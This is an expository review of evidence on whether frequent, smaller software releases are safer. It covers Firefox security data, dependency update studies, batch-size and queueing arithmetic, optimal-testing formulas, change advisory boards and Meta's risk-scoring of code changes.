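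The honeymoon after each release may also not be due to attackers having to learn new code. Mozilla publishes Firefox's source code throughout development, so anyone could start studying a new feature 12 to 18 weeks before most users received it. If attackers still needed several more weeks after the release, either the code took them a long time to learn or they waited until it had enough users to be worth attacking. Waiting for more users would produce a quiet period after each release even if attackers needed no time to learn the code.

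AI makes it harder to rely on a honeymoon, which depends on attackers needing weeks or months to get to know unfamiliar code. In 2026 Mozilla reported that a single AI model had found 271 flaws in Firefox, about as many as people disclosed in a typical year after the switch to rapid release (an average of 30 every six weeks). A model that can search a large program for flaws within hours could examine new code on the day Mozilla publishes it.

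The figure of 271 alone doesn't show whether the flaws were in new or old code. If many were in old code, people had missed them for years despite having ample time to learn that code. The disclosures Clark's team counted would then have been a small part of the flaws in each version, fast or slow.

Mozilla can use the same tools as its attackers, and can run them on Nightly before a change reaches most users. Security then depends less on how unfamiliar the code is to attackers and more on who searches it first and how quickly a fix is released. A pipeline that holds ordinary fixes for 12 weeks or more puts users at risk if attackers can use a model to find the same flaw in the meantime, since the source code, including the fix, is public. Being able to make an unscheduled release may protect users better than a short regular cycle does.

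### Software packages that release more often

Most programs rely on dependencies, which are packages that other people wrote. When someone fixes a flaw in a package, every program that uses it has to update to the fixed version. Frequent releases give a project more chances to make that update.

In *Faster Releases, Fewer Risks*, Shafin, Rabbi and colleagues (2025) studied 10,000 randomly chosen packages from Maven, a system for sharing Java code. Packages that released more often tended to have fewer known flaws in their dependencies. The correlation was −0.4977, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line decrease and 0 would be no straight-line relation. Packages with fewer than two releases a year averaged 20 known flaws in their dependencies, while those with more than ten consistently had fewer than five.

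These flaws were in outside code that the packages used. The study didn't count flaws in the packages' own code, so it can't show whether frequent releases lead programmers to introduce more or fewer of them.

The correlation is also weak evidence that releasing more often would help a given package. Abandoned packages release rarely and also stop updating their dependencies because nobody maintains them, and releasing the same code more often wouldn't make them safer.

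The age of the versions could also explain some of the correlation. The researchers used a database from August 2024, which lists the flaws known by then. People had had 12 years to find flaws in the code that a 2012 version depends on, but only one year for a 2023 version. If packages that release slowly also tend to have older versions in the database, they will look worse even if their maintainers were just as careful.

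The link between release speed and repairs to a package's own flaws is weaker. *Chasing the Clock* (Rabbi, Champa and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,411 Maven packages with known vulnerabilities and found a correlation of −0.25 between release speed and the time it took to remove a flaw. That time was measured from the release of the first affected version, so the average of 1,433 days for critical flaws includes the years before anyone knew about them. Some link between the two measures is also unavoidable, because a package that releases once a year usually can't remove a flaw within a month.

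The way a project updates its dependencies also matters. In *Dependency Practices for Vulnerability Mitigation*, Javan Jafari, Costa and colleagues (2023) followed 458 vulnerabilities through 201,027 packages on npm, the main system for sharing JavaScript code. Once a fix was available for a flawed package, the packages that used it took more than six months on average to adopt the fix. A package's release frequency, age and rules for accepting updates helped to predict whether it would adopt fixes quickly.

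Those rules can make a new release unnecessary. A developer can set an npm package to accept newer versions of a dependency automatically. If the rule allows the repaired version, anyone who installs the package gets the repair, even if the developer hasn't released anything for a year. If the rule allows only the smallest kind of update, the package misses about 30% of repairs on average. Javan Jafari and colleagues show which packages get repairs quickly, but not what would happen if a slow package began releasing more often. Changing that package's update rule might help more than releasing it more often.

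### What happens when fast projects go faster?

For projects that already release every few weeks, speeding up further seems to make little difference to how they handle bugs. *Does the duration of rapid release cycles affect the bug handling activity?* (Jansen, Abou Khalil and colleagues, 2021) studied 420 open-source projects that released every 5 to 35 days on average. The researchers sorted the gaps between releases into ranges, such as 2 to 5 days and 6 to 20 days, and compared projects with different patterns of gaps. They found no significant difference in how many bugs developers fixed, how long the fixes took or how often bugs survived from one release to the next.

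This result doesn't show that a weekly release is as safe as a monthly one. Jansen's team measured how developers handled reported bugs, and a project could introduce twice as many bugs and still fix the same share. The team also compared different projects, so better automated tests in the faster ones could be hiding any harm from the extra speed, as they could in DORA's surveys.

Two 2016 studies of Facebook come closer to following one organisation as it sped up. In *Continuous Deployment of Mobile Software at Facebook*, Rossi and colleagues describe how the company went from releasing its Android app every eight weeks to every week over about four years. They found that release frequency did not directly affect software quality or developer productivity. In *Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA*, Savor and colleagues studied Facebook and OANDA, a currency trading company, which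 both deployed code continuously. They report that an engineering team could grow 20-fold and its code 50-fold without harming quality or productivity.

Facebook employees helped to write both papers, and neither had a comparable group of teams that kept to the old pace. Rossi and colleagues explain the steady quality by saying that releasing more often forced Facebook to automate more of its release process. They also considered trials by employees and early users essential to keeping quality up. Neither study examined weekly releases without that automation and those trials, which limits how far other companies can rely on the result.

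## Why would smaller releases be safer, and when is longer testing worth it?

If smaller releases are safer, it is mostly because the team can find each fault faster and undo it more easily. Splitting the same work into smaller releases doesn't remove any faults. Longer testing does, but each extra day finds fewer than the day before, so eventually another day of testing costs more than it saves. That point comes later when failures after release are expensive, and sooner when the developer can patch them cheaply.

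### What changes when a team splits a release?

Suppose a team has finished 50 changes, and each has a 1% chance of causing a failure, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 work is 0.99^50, or 60.5%, so a release containing all of them has a 39.5% chance of failing. In general, if each of n changes has an independent probability p of causing a failure, releasing them together fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

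If the team releases the 50 changes one at a time, each release has a 1% chance of failing. The expected number of faults is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 whether the changes ship together or separately, and the chance that at least one goes wrong is 39.5% in both cases.

A team could cut its change fail rate from 39.5% to 1% by splitting its releases, even though the same faults would reach the same users. The average number of failed deployments would rise from 0.395 to 0.5, because a combined release with two faults counts as one failure. This arithmetic may explain some of the stability that DORA's surveys find among teams that release often.

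The 1% figure is realistic for at least one kind of fault. *Risk-Aware Batch Testing for Performance Regression Detection* (Sayedsalehi, Rigby and Mierzwinski, 2026) covers a year of changes to Firefox. Mozilla had confirmed that 98 of the 11,384 changes, or 0.9%, made the browser perform worse, for example by loading pages more slowly. Mozilla runs its performance tests on batches of a handful to several dozen changes. At the observed rate, a batch of 50 would have about a 35% chance of containing at least one bad change.

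### Where does the benefit come from?

Some changes work alone but fail together, a risk the calculation above doesn't include. Fifty changes form 1,225 pairs, any of which might clash. Releasing the changes one at a time still produces every pair eventually, but only a few at once. The tenth release adds nine new pairs, all involving the new change, and the developer who wrote it could test it with the other nine already in place.

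Such clashes were common at Uber. *Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues, 2019) examined changes that programmers were making at the same time to the same parts of the company's mobile apps. With two such changes, there was a 5% chance that the second would work alone but break the program when combined with the first. With 16, the last had a 40% chance of clashing with the others. Before one launch, Uber's engineers merged hundreds of changes within minutes. Each had passed its tests, but together they slowed the app badly, and the engineers spent several hours finding the cause.

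The Uber figures are about merging code rather than releasing it. If a team's programmers work separately for weeks, they will run into the same clashes when they combine their code, even if the team's releases are small.

Small releases also make diagnosis faster. If a release contains only one change, engineers don't have to search for the one that caused a failure. When a larger batch fails, they often search by bisection, which *BISCEPTER* (2026) describes. They start with an old version that works and a new one that doesn't, and test the version halfway between. The result shows which half contains the bad change, and they repeat the process on that half. Searching 50 changes this way takes up to six tests. Each test can require rebuilding the whole system, and if one takes four hours, six take a full day.

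Better tools can reduce this advantage by making it easier to find the bad change in a larger batch. The makers of SAP HANA, a database system, run their more extensive tests once a day on batches of changes. In a sample of 23 failures, the batches averaged 18 changes. *Identifying Bug Inducing Commits by Combining Fault Localisation and Code Change Histories* (2025) tested a program that ranks the changes in a batch by how likely each is to have caused the failure. The bad change was among the top five in 87% of the failures.

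A small release is also easier to undo. If a release contains 50 changes and one is bad, rolling back the release also removes the 49 good ones, which may include a security patch. If the team releases each change separately, it can roll back only the bad one, provided it notices the problem before releasing other changes that depend on that one.

Finally, programmers learn about their mistakes sooner. Someone who finishes a change the day after a monthly release waits almost a month to see how it works for users, and by then may have forgotten the details. DORA's *Working in small batches* warns that teams lose this benefit if they split their work into small pieces but recombine them before testing or release.

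These gains have to outweigh any loss of care. Suppose that frequent releases make reviewers a little hasty, and p rises from 1% to 1.2%. The 50 changes now contain 0.6 faults on average instead of 0.5, so the average fault must do more than a sixth less damage for the split to reduce total harm. Faster recovery could easily reduce the damage from outages by that much, but not the damage from faults whose harm is instant and irreversible.

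### When do small releases fail to help?

Small releases are a poor choice when every release needs an expensive test. Reinertsen's *Understanding the Magic of Lean Product Development* plots the trade-off as two costs. As the batch grows, the fixed cost of a release, such as a full round of manual tests, falls per change, but the cost of holding back finished changes rises.

In a simple version of the calculation, F is the fixed cost of a release, r is the number of changes the team finishes per day, and h is the daily cost of keeping one finished change waiting. In a batch of n changes, each waits about n/(2r) days on average, so the cost per change is F/n + hn/(2r). This is lowest when n = √(2rF/h).

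With five changes a day, a fixed cost of $1,000 per release and a waiting cost of $10 a day per change, the best batch is about 32 changes. If automation cuts the fixed cost to $10, the best batch is about three. If a manager orders batches of three without automating anything, the team must either pay $1,000 for every three changes or skip some of the tests.

Large batches can even speed up feedback when tests rarely fail. Fallahzadeh, Bavand and Rigby (2023) point out in *Accelerating Continuous Integration with Parallel Batch Testing* that if 50 changes need the same tests and pass as one batch, the team saves 49 test runs. They cite earlier work showing that batching with bisection shortens the average wait for results as long as fewer than 40% of builds fail. About 8.5% failed in the month of Chrome data they studied.

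Teams can also vary the batch size. Sayedsalehi and colleagues trained a model to predict which Firefox changes were likely to hurt performance, then simulated testing the risky ones sooner. Their best method used 32% fewer test runs than a simulation of Mozilla's existing practice. The average time to find a bad change stayed about the same, and the longest time fell by 26%. The model was only moderately good at spotting risky changes, so a team may not need accurate predictions to benefit.

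Splitting a release also requires each change to work on its own. If one change alters how a shop's database stores prices and another lets the checkout read the new format, releasing the first alone breaks the checkout. DORA suggests hiding unfinished features behind feature flags until all their parts are in place.

The team must also be able to detect failures quickly. If it releases one change at a time, twice every working day, and discovers a fault after three months, it has about 126 releases to search. That is as much searching as if it had released all the changes together. Crashes usually show up within hours, but security flaws can go unnoticed for months, as they did in Firefox.

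### What happens when releases wait for a review team?

Releasing more often creates more review requests. If the number of reviewers stays the same, they become a bottleneck, and waiting times can grow much faster than the number of requests.

Suppose a safety review takes four days on average and the team handles one at a time, so the team can complete μ = 0.25 reviews a day. If λ requests arrive per day, the average time from request to finished review is 1/(μ − λ) days.

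| One request every | Share of time reviewers are busy | Average time to a finished review | Part spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 40% | 6.7 days | 2.7 days |
| 5 days | 80% | 20 days | 16 days |
| 4.5 days | 89% | 36 days | 32 days |
| 4.2 days | 95% | 84 days | 80 days |

When requests arrive every 4.5 days instead of every 5, there is only 11% more work, but the average request takes 80% longer. If they arrive every 4 days or more often, the queue keeps growing.

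Requests wait because arrivals and review times are irregular. If a request arrived exactly every five days and each review took exactly four, no request would wait. In practice, three requests may arrive in one week and none in the next two. Reviewers can't use idle weeks to work on requests that haven't arrived, and the busier they are on average, the longer they take to clear a backlog. A manager who sees reviewers idle a fifth of the time may therefore be wrong to give them more work. *Six Myths of Product Development* (Harvard Business Review, 2012) lists as a fallacy the belief that keeping people fully busy improves performance.

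The formula assumes that requests arrive at random at a steady average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with most short and a few very long. It also assumes that a single team takes requests in order and that nobody gives up waiting. Real reviews may be more regular. If every review took exactly four days and requests still arrived at random, one every five days on average, each request would take an average of 12 days instead of 20. If requests bunch up before a deadline, waits are longer than the table shows. Reviewers may also work faster under pressure, which keeps the queue short but may cause them to miss more.

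The effect of smaller releases on the review queue depends on how much less time each review takes. Suppose the team that gets a request every five days puts ten changes in each release. If developers submit the changes separately and each takes a tenth as long to review, the average time to a finished review falls from 20 days to two. But if each review also needs a tenth of a day of preparation, such as setting up a test system, it takes half a day. With two requests arriving every day, the reviewers are always busy and the queue grows without limit.

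Automated checks can form queues as well. In an example from Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, 1,000 changes are submitted in a day and checked one after another for 30 minutes each, so the last one waits more than 20 days. Companies can buy more computers, but the order of work matters too. At Uber, small changes used to get stuck behind large ones that took a long time to build. *CI at Scale* (Juloori, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company began to let a small change go first if it gave the same result with or without the large one. This and other scheduling improvements cut the longest waits, measured at the 95th percentile, by 37%.

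### How long should a team test?

In 1980, Okumoto and Goel published a formula for how long to test software before release. It weighs the cost of another day of testing against the cost of the faults that day would find. It uses these quantities:

- T is the number of days of testing before release.
- a is the number of faults that testing would be expected to find if it went on for ever.
- b is the rate at which testing finds each remaining fault. At b = 0.1 per day, it finds roughly a tenth of the remaining faults each day.
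- c1 is the cost of fixing a fault during testing.
- c2 is the cost of a fault that appears after release, which is higher than c1.
- c3 is the cost of a day of testing. It can include the cost of delaying the release.

Let m(t) be the expected number of faults found by day t, and a the expected total number of faults. Testing finds faults at a rate proportional to the number remaining, so dm/dt = b(a − m), where b is the constant of proportionality. Starting from m(0) = 0, this gives m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)).

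If users eventually run into every fault that testing missed, the total cost is

C(T) = c1·m(T) + c2·(a − m(T)) + c3·T.

On day T, testing finds faults at a rate of ab·e^(−bT) per day, and each one saves c2 − c1. The team should stop when the daily saving has fallen to the daily cost:

ab·e^(−bT)·(c2 − c1) = c3.

Solving for T gives the best testing time:

T* = (1/b) ln(ab(c2 − c1)/c3).

The table applies the formula to a product with b = 0.1, c1 = 1 and c3 = 5.

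| Faults at the start (a) | Cost of a fault after release (c2) | Best testing time | Faults left at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 29 days | 5.6 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 76 days | 0.05 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 days | 5.6 |

Making failures 100 times as expensive multiplies the testing time by only about 2.6, because testing removes most of the faults early on. The testing time depends on the logarithm of c2 − c1, so bad estimates of that difference change it fairly little. A team that underestimates c2 − c1 by half will stop about seven days too soon.

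The first and last rows leave the same number of faults because the best time to stop testing is always when c3/(b(c2 − c1)) faults remain. If a release starts with fewer faults than that, the best choice under the formula is no testing at all. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (Awasthi and Chaudhary, 2009) gives this as one of the policy's two cases.

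Splitting a release can therefore make it less safe. Suppose the team divides the product with 100 faults into ten releases with ten faults each, and b and c3 stay the same. The formula then gives about six days of testing per release, or 59 days in total. That is twice as long as for the single release, yet 56 faults reach users instead of 5.6. The single release does better because testers search for all 100 faults at once.

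The result is different if testers can focus on what changed. If they find each fault ten times as fast because they have a tenth as much to search, each small release needs 2.9 days of testing. The ten releases total 29 days and 5.6 faults, the same as the single release, but most of the work reaches users sooner. Small releases therefore need less testing each, which may be hard for AI developers to achieve if a small model update needs the same evaluations as a new model.

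### What does the formula leave out?

The formula is more useful for understanding the trade-off than for choosing a date. Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, write that most formulas of this kind are "either unused or untested". They tried this one on 397 faults recorded in a real project, using invented costs and updating the estimates with each batch of data. Releasing as soon as the formula indicated it would have cost 21% more than releasing at the best time. Waiting for the same result many times in a row brought the extra cost below 1%. This is only one project, but it suggests that a team should not stop testing the first time the formula indicates release.

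The costs are also hard to know. Many people in software believe that a fault costs far more to fix the later it is found, which would make c2 much larger than c1. *Diseased disciplines* traces a popular version of this claim to a misquoted chart. The original chart showed that, among faults found after release, those introduced earlier cost more to fix.

More seriously, the formula treats all faults as equally easy to find. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) lists this among the model's assumptions, along with instant and perfect repairs. Suppose one fault is severe and ten times as hard to find as the others, with b = 0.01. After 76 days of testing, almost none of the ordinary faults remain, but the severe one still has a 47% chance of remaining.

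The team's tests can't find some faults at all. The formula excludes these faults from a, so they don't affect the best testing time, and a team could test for the full 76 days and still release all of them. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, note that testers often can't reproduce a customer's error even with the same input, because the cause lies in how the program interacts with the customer's system. More days of the same tests would not help, but a different kind of test or a staged rollout on customers' real systems might.

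Faults also do not always run out. *Software Security Economics* found no support for a decline in the rate at which projects fixed vulnerabilities. The steady rate could mean that programmers kept adding new flaws. But if testing does find flaws at a constant rate, each day of testing saves the same amount, so the formula implies that a team should either not test at all or never stop.

The formula also stops working when a failure can do unlimited harm. The best testing time grows with c2, and Awasthi and Chaudhary note that if c2 is high enough, the best choice is never to use the software. If a disaster is possible but very unlikely, the answer depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure well. It may then make more sense to limit what the product can do, or who can use it, than to calculate how many more days to test.

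### Why does patching encourage early release?

A patch reduces c2, the cost of a fault that users find. In the example with 100 faults, lowering c2 from 1,000 to 10 cuts the best testing time from 76 days to 29. A vendor that can patch cheaply therefore has less reason to keep testing.

Arora, Caulkins and Telang analysed this choice in *Sell First, Fix Later* (2006), using a mathematical model of a software company rather than data on actual releases. They argue that the larger the market, the more a vendor gains by releasing a buggier product early and patching it later, because a patch costs about the same to write however many people install it. A $100,000 patch works out at $10 per customer for a product with 10,000 customers, and at one cent for a product with 10 million. Makers of physical goods don't have this advantage, since a carmaker has to replace a faulty part in every car.

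In the model, a monopolist releases its software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This is probably because a monopolist charges a high price and so sells fewer copies, which leaves it with less to gain from an early release. A 2003 version of the paper also covers two competing companies. The one with the more valuable product releases earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first, but it also invests more in patches.

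Making the vendor pay for more of the damage may not delay the release either. A company that runs its software on its own servers, as most online services do, bears more of the cost of faults than one whose customers run the software themselves. *Patching the Cloud* (2015) extends the earlier model to companies that run their own software. In the extended model, these companies do best by releasing earlier, with more faults, and fixing a smaller share of them.

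Whether early release is good for users depends on whether the patches reach them and work. Many Firefox users stayed on old versions, and automatic updates would reach people like them. But patches can be unstable too, as August, Dao and Kim point out in a study that models the choice between automatic patching and letting users decide. Some Microsoft patches have crashed the computers they were meant to repair. Patches can't repair some failures, such as the release of private data, and a vendor that counts on fixing problems later will test too little for these.

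## Does approval by outside reviewers prevent failures?

DORA's surveys have repeatedly linked approval by an outside board to slower delivery, but not to fewer failed deployments. This is only weak evidence that boards don't prevent failures, because companies tend to send them the riskiest changes and to add approvals after something has gone wrong. Better evidence supports scoring each change for risk and having people who know the code give the riskiest ones extra attention.

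### What does a change advisory board do?

Change advisory boards help to assess, prioritise and schedule changes as well as approve or reject them, according to *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British banks, insurers and investment firms. Forrester's *The New Change Management* describes the classic version, in which a programmer files a request and then appears before a board that meets every two weeks. A change that becomes ready at a random time waits a week on average for the next meeting, however short the board's discussion of it is.

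Forrester, a research firm, lists three aims of this process: coordination, lower risk and an audit trail. Coordination can prevent incidents even if the board never finds a fault. If one team plans to move a database on the same night that another plans to change the payment system, the board can schedule them for different nights.

Many firms send only some changes to the board. The FCA calls a change "major" if the firm considers it high risk or high impact. Major changes usually need approval from both management and the board.

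### What did DORA find?

Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* first reported that throughput was much lower where deployments needed outside approval. Recovery times were no better, and the effect on failed changes was negligible. Teams that relied on peer review performed better. The report drew on more than 9,200 survey responses from 110 countries, but the sample was not random.

The result for failures is weaker evidence than it looks. In the same survey, change fail rate did not correlate with any specific practice, including automated testing. If the survey missed a benefit from automated testing, it could easily have missed one from approval boards.

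In *Accelerate*, Forsgren, Humble and Kim report that outside approval had no correlation with change fail rate, but correlated with slower delivery and slower recovery. They call it "worse than having no change approval process at all", though all the harm they found was in measures that depend heavily on release speed.

DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* measured heavyweight approval, where an outside board or a senior manager must approve significant changes, separately from having a clear, lightweight process. Respondents with heavyweight approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, and those with a clear process were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers. DORA again found no evidence that heavyweight approval was associated with a lower change fail rate.

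DORA also tested whether more approvals slow a team down, so that it releases larger batches less often, and whether those larger batches fail more. It reports that its data supported this explanation. If so, a board could catch many faults and still show no overall benefit, because the larger batches cause as many failures as the reviews prevent. A company in that position should keep the reviewers but have them look at each change as it arrives. DORA's published results don't distinguish this case from one where the board catches nothing.

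One sentence in the 2019 report describes heavyweight approval as "negatively correlated with change failure rates" in earlier research, which would mean that heavyweight approval went with fewer failures. This is probably a mistake, since the 2014 report found a negligible effect and the next paragraph of the 2019 report is consistent with that finding.

Cause and effect may also run the other way, because organisations often add approvals after bad releases, as DORA notes.

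Forrester's research found that sending every change to a board was not associated with better availability or a lower change fail rate. Companies that considered their change management effective had much better availability, but part of that link may be circular, because people whose service rarely goes down are likely to rate their change management as effective. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020) has the same weakness when it links effective change management to automation and less manual approval.

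### What did the FCA find in a million changes?

The FCA used firms' own records of changes and incidents, which makes its figures more reliable than survey respondents' estimates. It collected 18 measures for 2019 from 23 firms (eight wholesale, eight retail and seven insurers). Another four firms supplied complete logs.

| Type of change | Number in 2019 | Share causing an incident |
|---|---|---|
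| All changes | Over 1 million | 1.6% |
| Major changes | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency changes | Over 33,000 | 1.5% |

The 1.6% is approximate, because the FCA puts the number of incidents at 13,767 in one place and nearly 20,000 in another. Most incidents were minor. Customers noticed about 14% of the incidents, and the FCA also counts component failures that had not yet affected the service. Still, changes caused 24% of the incidents that firms rated as high severity.

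Change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. The FCA questioned whether such boards provide much assurance, and suggested that many act more like "flight control". Company directors seemed less worried, and most said in a confidential questionnaire that they were confident they could assess risks and approve major changes.

Firms with smaller, more frequent releases did better on the FCA's "change success rate", which combined the number of incidents per change with their severity, their duration and whether customers noticed. Most firms changed their core systems between monthly and quarterly. Among those that did so at least weekly, 78% had mostly or fully automated deployment, and 89% used microservices, which are parts of a program that a team can release independently. Frequent releasers also tended to have less outdated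 technology. The FCA doesn't report how much of their advantage remained after allowing for these differences. Some of the advantage may be arithmetic, since splitting a release into several lowers the number of incidents per change even if it prevents none.

Firms that had kept the same governance arrangements for more than a year also had fewer incidents per change. Their reviews may have improved with practice. But firms revisited their arrangements after studying what had gone wrong, so new arrangements could be a sign of recent failures.

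Firms that described more of their work as DevOps had a slightly higher failure rate. The FCA drew no firm conclusion from this because the sample was small. The same caution should apply to its findings on release frequency and governance, which compare the same few firms. The review is good evidence of how often changes cause incidents, but not of why some firms have fewer incidents.

### Can a board that approves almost everything be useful?

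Major changes get the most scrutiny and still fail more than twice as often as others, and boards approve nearly all of them. Neither figure shows that boards are useless.

Firms label changes as major because they expect them to be risky. Major changes could therefore fail more often than average even if the board had prevented many failures. People at the FCA's workshops said major changes failed more often because they were complex and hard to split up.

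A good board would also have a high approval rate if most changes were sound. If 4% of changes would fail, a board with perfect foresight would approve the other 96%.

Suppose a board rejects 80 of 1,000 major changes, and 35 of the 920 it approves (3.8%) fail. If all 80 rejected changes would have failed, the board prevented 80 of 115 failures, or 70%. If it chose the 80 at random, about three of them would have failed, so it prevented about 8% of failures. The FCA's figures are consistent with both cases.

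Researchers could find out which is closer to the truth by comparing changes that only just needed board approval with similar ones that only just avoided it. Neither DORA nor the FCA made this comparison.

The boards that rejected nothing are harder to defend. The 23 firms averaged about 3,000 major changes a year each. At an incident rate of 3.8%, that is more than 110 incidents per firm. A board that approves every change can't prevent incidents by blocking changes, but it might still help by rescheduling them, or because programmers prepare more carefully if they expect questions.

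Boards may have too little time to find faults. A single board that met every two weeks and considered 3,000 changes a year would review about 115 at each meeting. If the meeting lasted three hours, each change would get around 90 seconds. Large firms may well have several boards, or boards that meet more often, but even ten minutes is little time to find a subtle fault in unfamiliar code.

### Does closer code review reduce faults?

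DORA advises companies to replace outside approval with peer review, supported by automated tests. The evidence that closer peer review prevents failures is mixed.

*The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) compares components within four releases of three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. It measures coverage, the share of changes that anyone reviewed, and participation, how involved the reviewers were. After allowing for factors such as size, complexity and earlier faults, it estimates that low coverage was associated with up to two extra faults per component after release, and low participation with up to five. But coverage was a significant predictor in only two of the four releases. McIntosh's follow-up, *An empirical study of the impact of modern code review practices*, reports a similar link between reviewers' expertise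 and faults.

These links proved inconsistent when Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the Qt data and added data from Google's Chrome browser in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* The apparent effect of review changed from release to release and depended on which of several overlapping measures the researchers included. Models without any review measures fitted the data as well or better. Earlier faults, size and authorship predicted defects much more reliably.

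Krutauz and colleagues then mapped how all the measures related to one another and found no direct link between review and faults after release. Changes that nobody discussed tended to be in files with many earlier faults, and those files went on to have more. Poor review may therefore have looked harmful partly because it was common in code that was already fault-prone.

This doesn't show that a team could safely stop reviewing code. Chrome requires a review of every change, and developers reviewed 98% of the changes in one of the Qt releases, so there was hardly any unreviewed code for comparison. The changes differed mostly in how much reviewers discussed them, and reviewers may discuss a change at length because it is bad.

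### Holding back only the riskiest changes

Meta gives code changes a risk score and holds back high-scoring ones at sensitive times, such as weekends and the days around Black Friday. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, trained models to recognise changes likely to cause a serious incident. Meta's definition of a serious incident includes important privacy, security and billing problems as well as outages, so it covers more kinds of harm than most measures of stability.

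They tested the models on about 181,000 later changes, 305 of which had caused a serious incident. The table shows the share of those 305 that each method would have held back.

| Share of all changes held back | Choosing at random | Simple statistical model | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

Even with the best model, most of the changes held back would have done no harm. Holding back 5% would delay about 9,000 changes to catch 80 bad ones, or more than 110 for each one caught. As with longer testing, returns diminish: going from 10% to 50% would catch another 141 bad changes but delay 72,000 more changes, or about 500 for each one caught.

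Meta previously asked experts to list the parts of its code that were too important to change during a freeze. Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, estimate that these lists would have held back 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of those that caused outages. Holding back the same number of changes at random would have caught about 27.3% of the outage-causing ones, so the lists were only moderately better than chance. A model that scored each change would have caught 60.8% while holding back the same number. The experts marked files in advance without seeing the changes, so these results don't show how well they would judge a change they had read.

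During a winter holiday freeze, Meta used the model to hold back 16% of changes. Engineers released about a third of those anyway after giving a reason. Compared with the previous year, they released 42% more changes and had 52% fewer outages. The previous year was the only comparison, so other improvements at Meta may explain part of the drop. But the result shows that a company can release more during a freeze without having more outages.

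In *The state of the research* (2025), Meta also reports releasing more than 10,000 changes during a sensitive period in 2024 with "minimal production impact". This is less impressive than it sounds, because at the rate in the earlier test data, 10,000 ordinary changes would cause about 17 serious incidents, or about four if they all came from the half that the best model ranked as safer.

Amazon's Prime Video has a similar problem, because its freezes during live sport block every change, although only about 5% of changes cause incidents. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) built a model to flag risky changes for human review. It caught 79% of them in tests, and 93% of its warnings were correct. Meta's models did far worse, but their task was harder because bad changes were about 30 times rarer in Meta's data. Abreu and colleagues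 also tested their models only on changes made after those in the training data. The Prime Video team used cross-validation, which can let a model train on later changes and then be tested on earlier ones.

In the Prime Video data, the number of lines changed predicted risk poorly, and code complexity predicted it much better. A rule that exempts every small change from review could therefore let through some of the riskiest changes.

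### What happens when risky changes get an extra reviewer?

Meta also tested extra review in a randomised trial, so the comparison isn't skewed by riskier changes getting more scrutiny. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues took 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5% and gave about half of them an additional reviewer with relevant experience. Developers could still release such a change without resolving the warning, but they had to give a reason.

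Developers abandoned 13% more changes in the group with the extra reviewer, and 10% more changes ended up below the high-risk threshold. Reviewers left 6% more comments. The time from publishing a change to finishing it rose by only 0.45%.

The trial didn't measure whether any of this prevented incidents, and it was probably too small to do so. If about one in 110 of these changes would cause a serious incident, each group would have had about 70 incidents, and even a drop of a fifth could easily have been due to chance. The risk score is an imperfect substitute, because a developer might rewrite a change in a way that lowers the score without making the change safer.

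Meta lets some low-risk changes skip human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that had reviewed 535,000 changes and released 332,000 of them. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes.

The low incident rate is evidence that Meta can identify changes that need little review. It doesn't show that the automated reviewer is better than a person, because the system accepts only changes that already look safe, such as the removal of unused code. Even without this system, the safer half of changes in the 2024 test data caused serious incidents at about an eighth of the rate of the riskier half.

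### Stopping releases after too many failures

Google's handbook on running large services describes a way to limit releases based on how much a service has failed, without requiring anyone to judge individual changes. Each service has a target, such as working 99% of the time, and the remaining 1% is its error budget. In a 30-day month, that allows 7.2 hours of failure. The team can keep releasing while some of the budget remains. Once failures use up the budget, the handbook's example policy stops all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service meets its target again.

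Under this rule, a team with one 24-hour outage in a month would have to stop, but a team with six one-hour outages could continue because its outages totalled only six hours. The rule therefore favours teams that recover quickly, even if they fail more often.

An error budget also settles in advance who can stop a release, so a manager under pressure to launch can't easily reopen the question. Google presents it as a practice, not an experimental result, so it is unclear how many failures it prevents.

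The method suits harm that comes in small, countable amounts. It can miss a release that leaks private data, because the leak may use none of the error budget if every page still loads normally.

### What does a reviewer's independence add?

In DORA's comparisons, board members usually differ from peer reviewers in more than their independence from the team. They probably also know the code less well and have less time for each change.

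| Type of review | Independent of the team? | Knows the code? | Time for each change | Can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change advisory board | Yes | Often not well | Often little | Yes, but some boards never do |
| Peer review | No | Usually | Varies | Usually |
| Extra reviewer in Meta's trial | Not necessarily | Usually | Varies | No, the author can override |
| Error budget | Yes, managers set the rule in advance | Not needed | None needed | Yes |

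Boards could therefore perform poorly because they lack knowledge or time. Meta's trial suggests that knowledge and attention can matter even without the power to refuse a change. Developers abandoned more changes when they had an extra reviewer, although reviewers did not formally reject significantly more.

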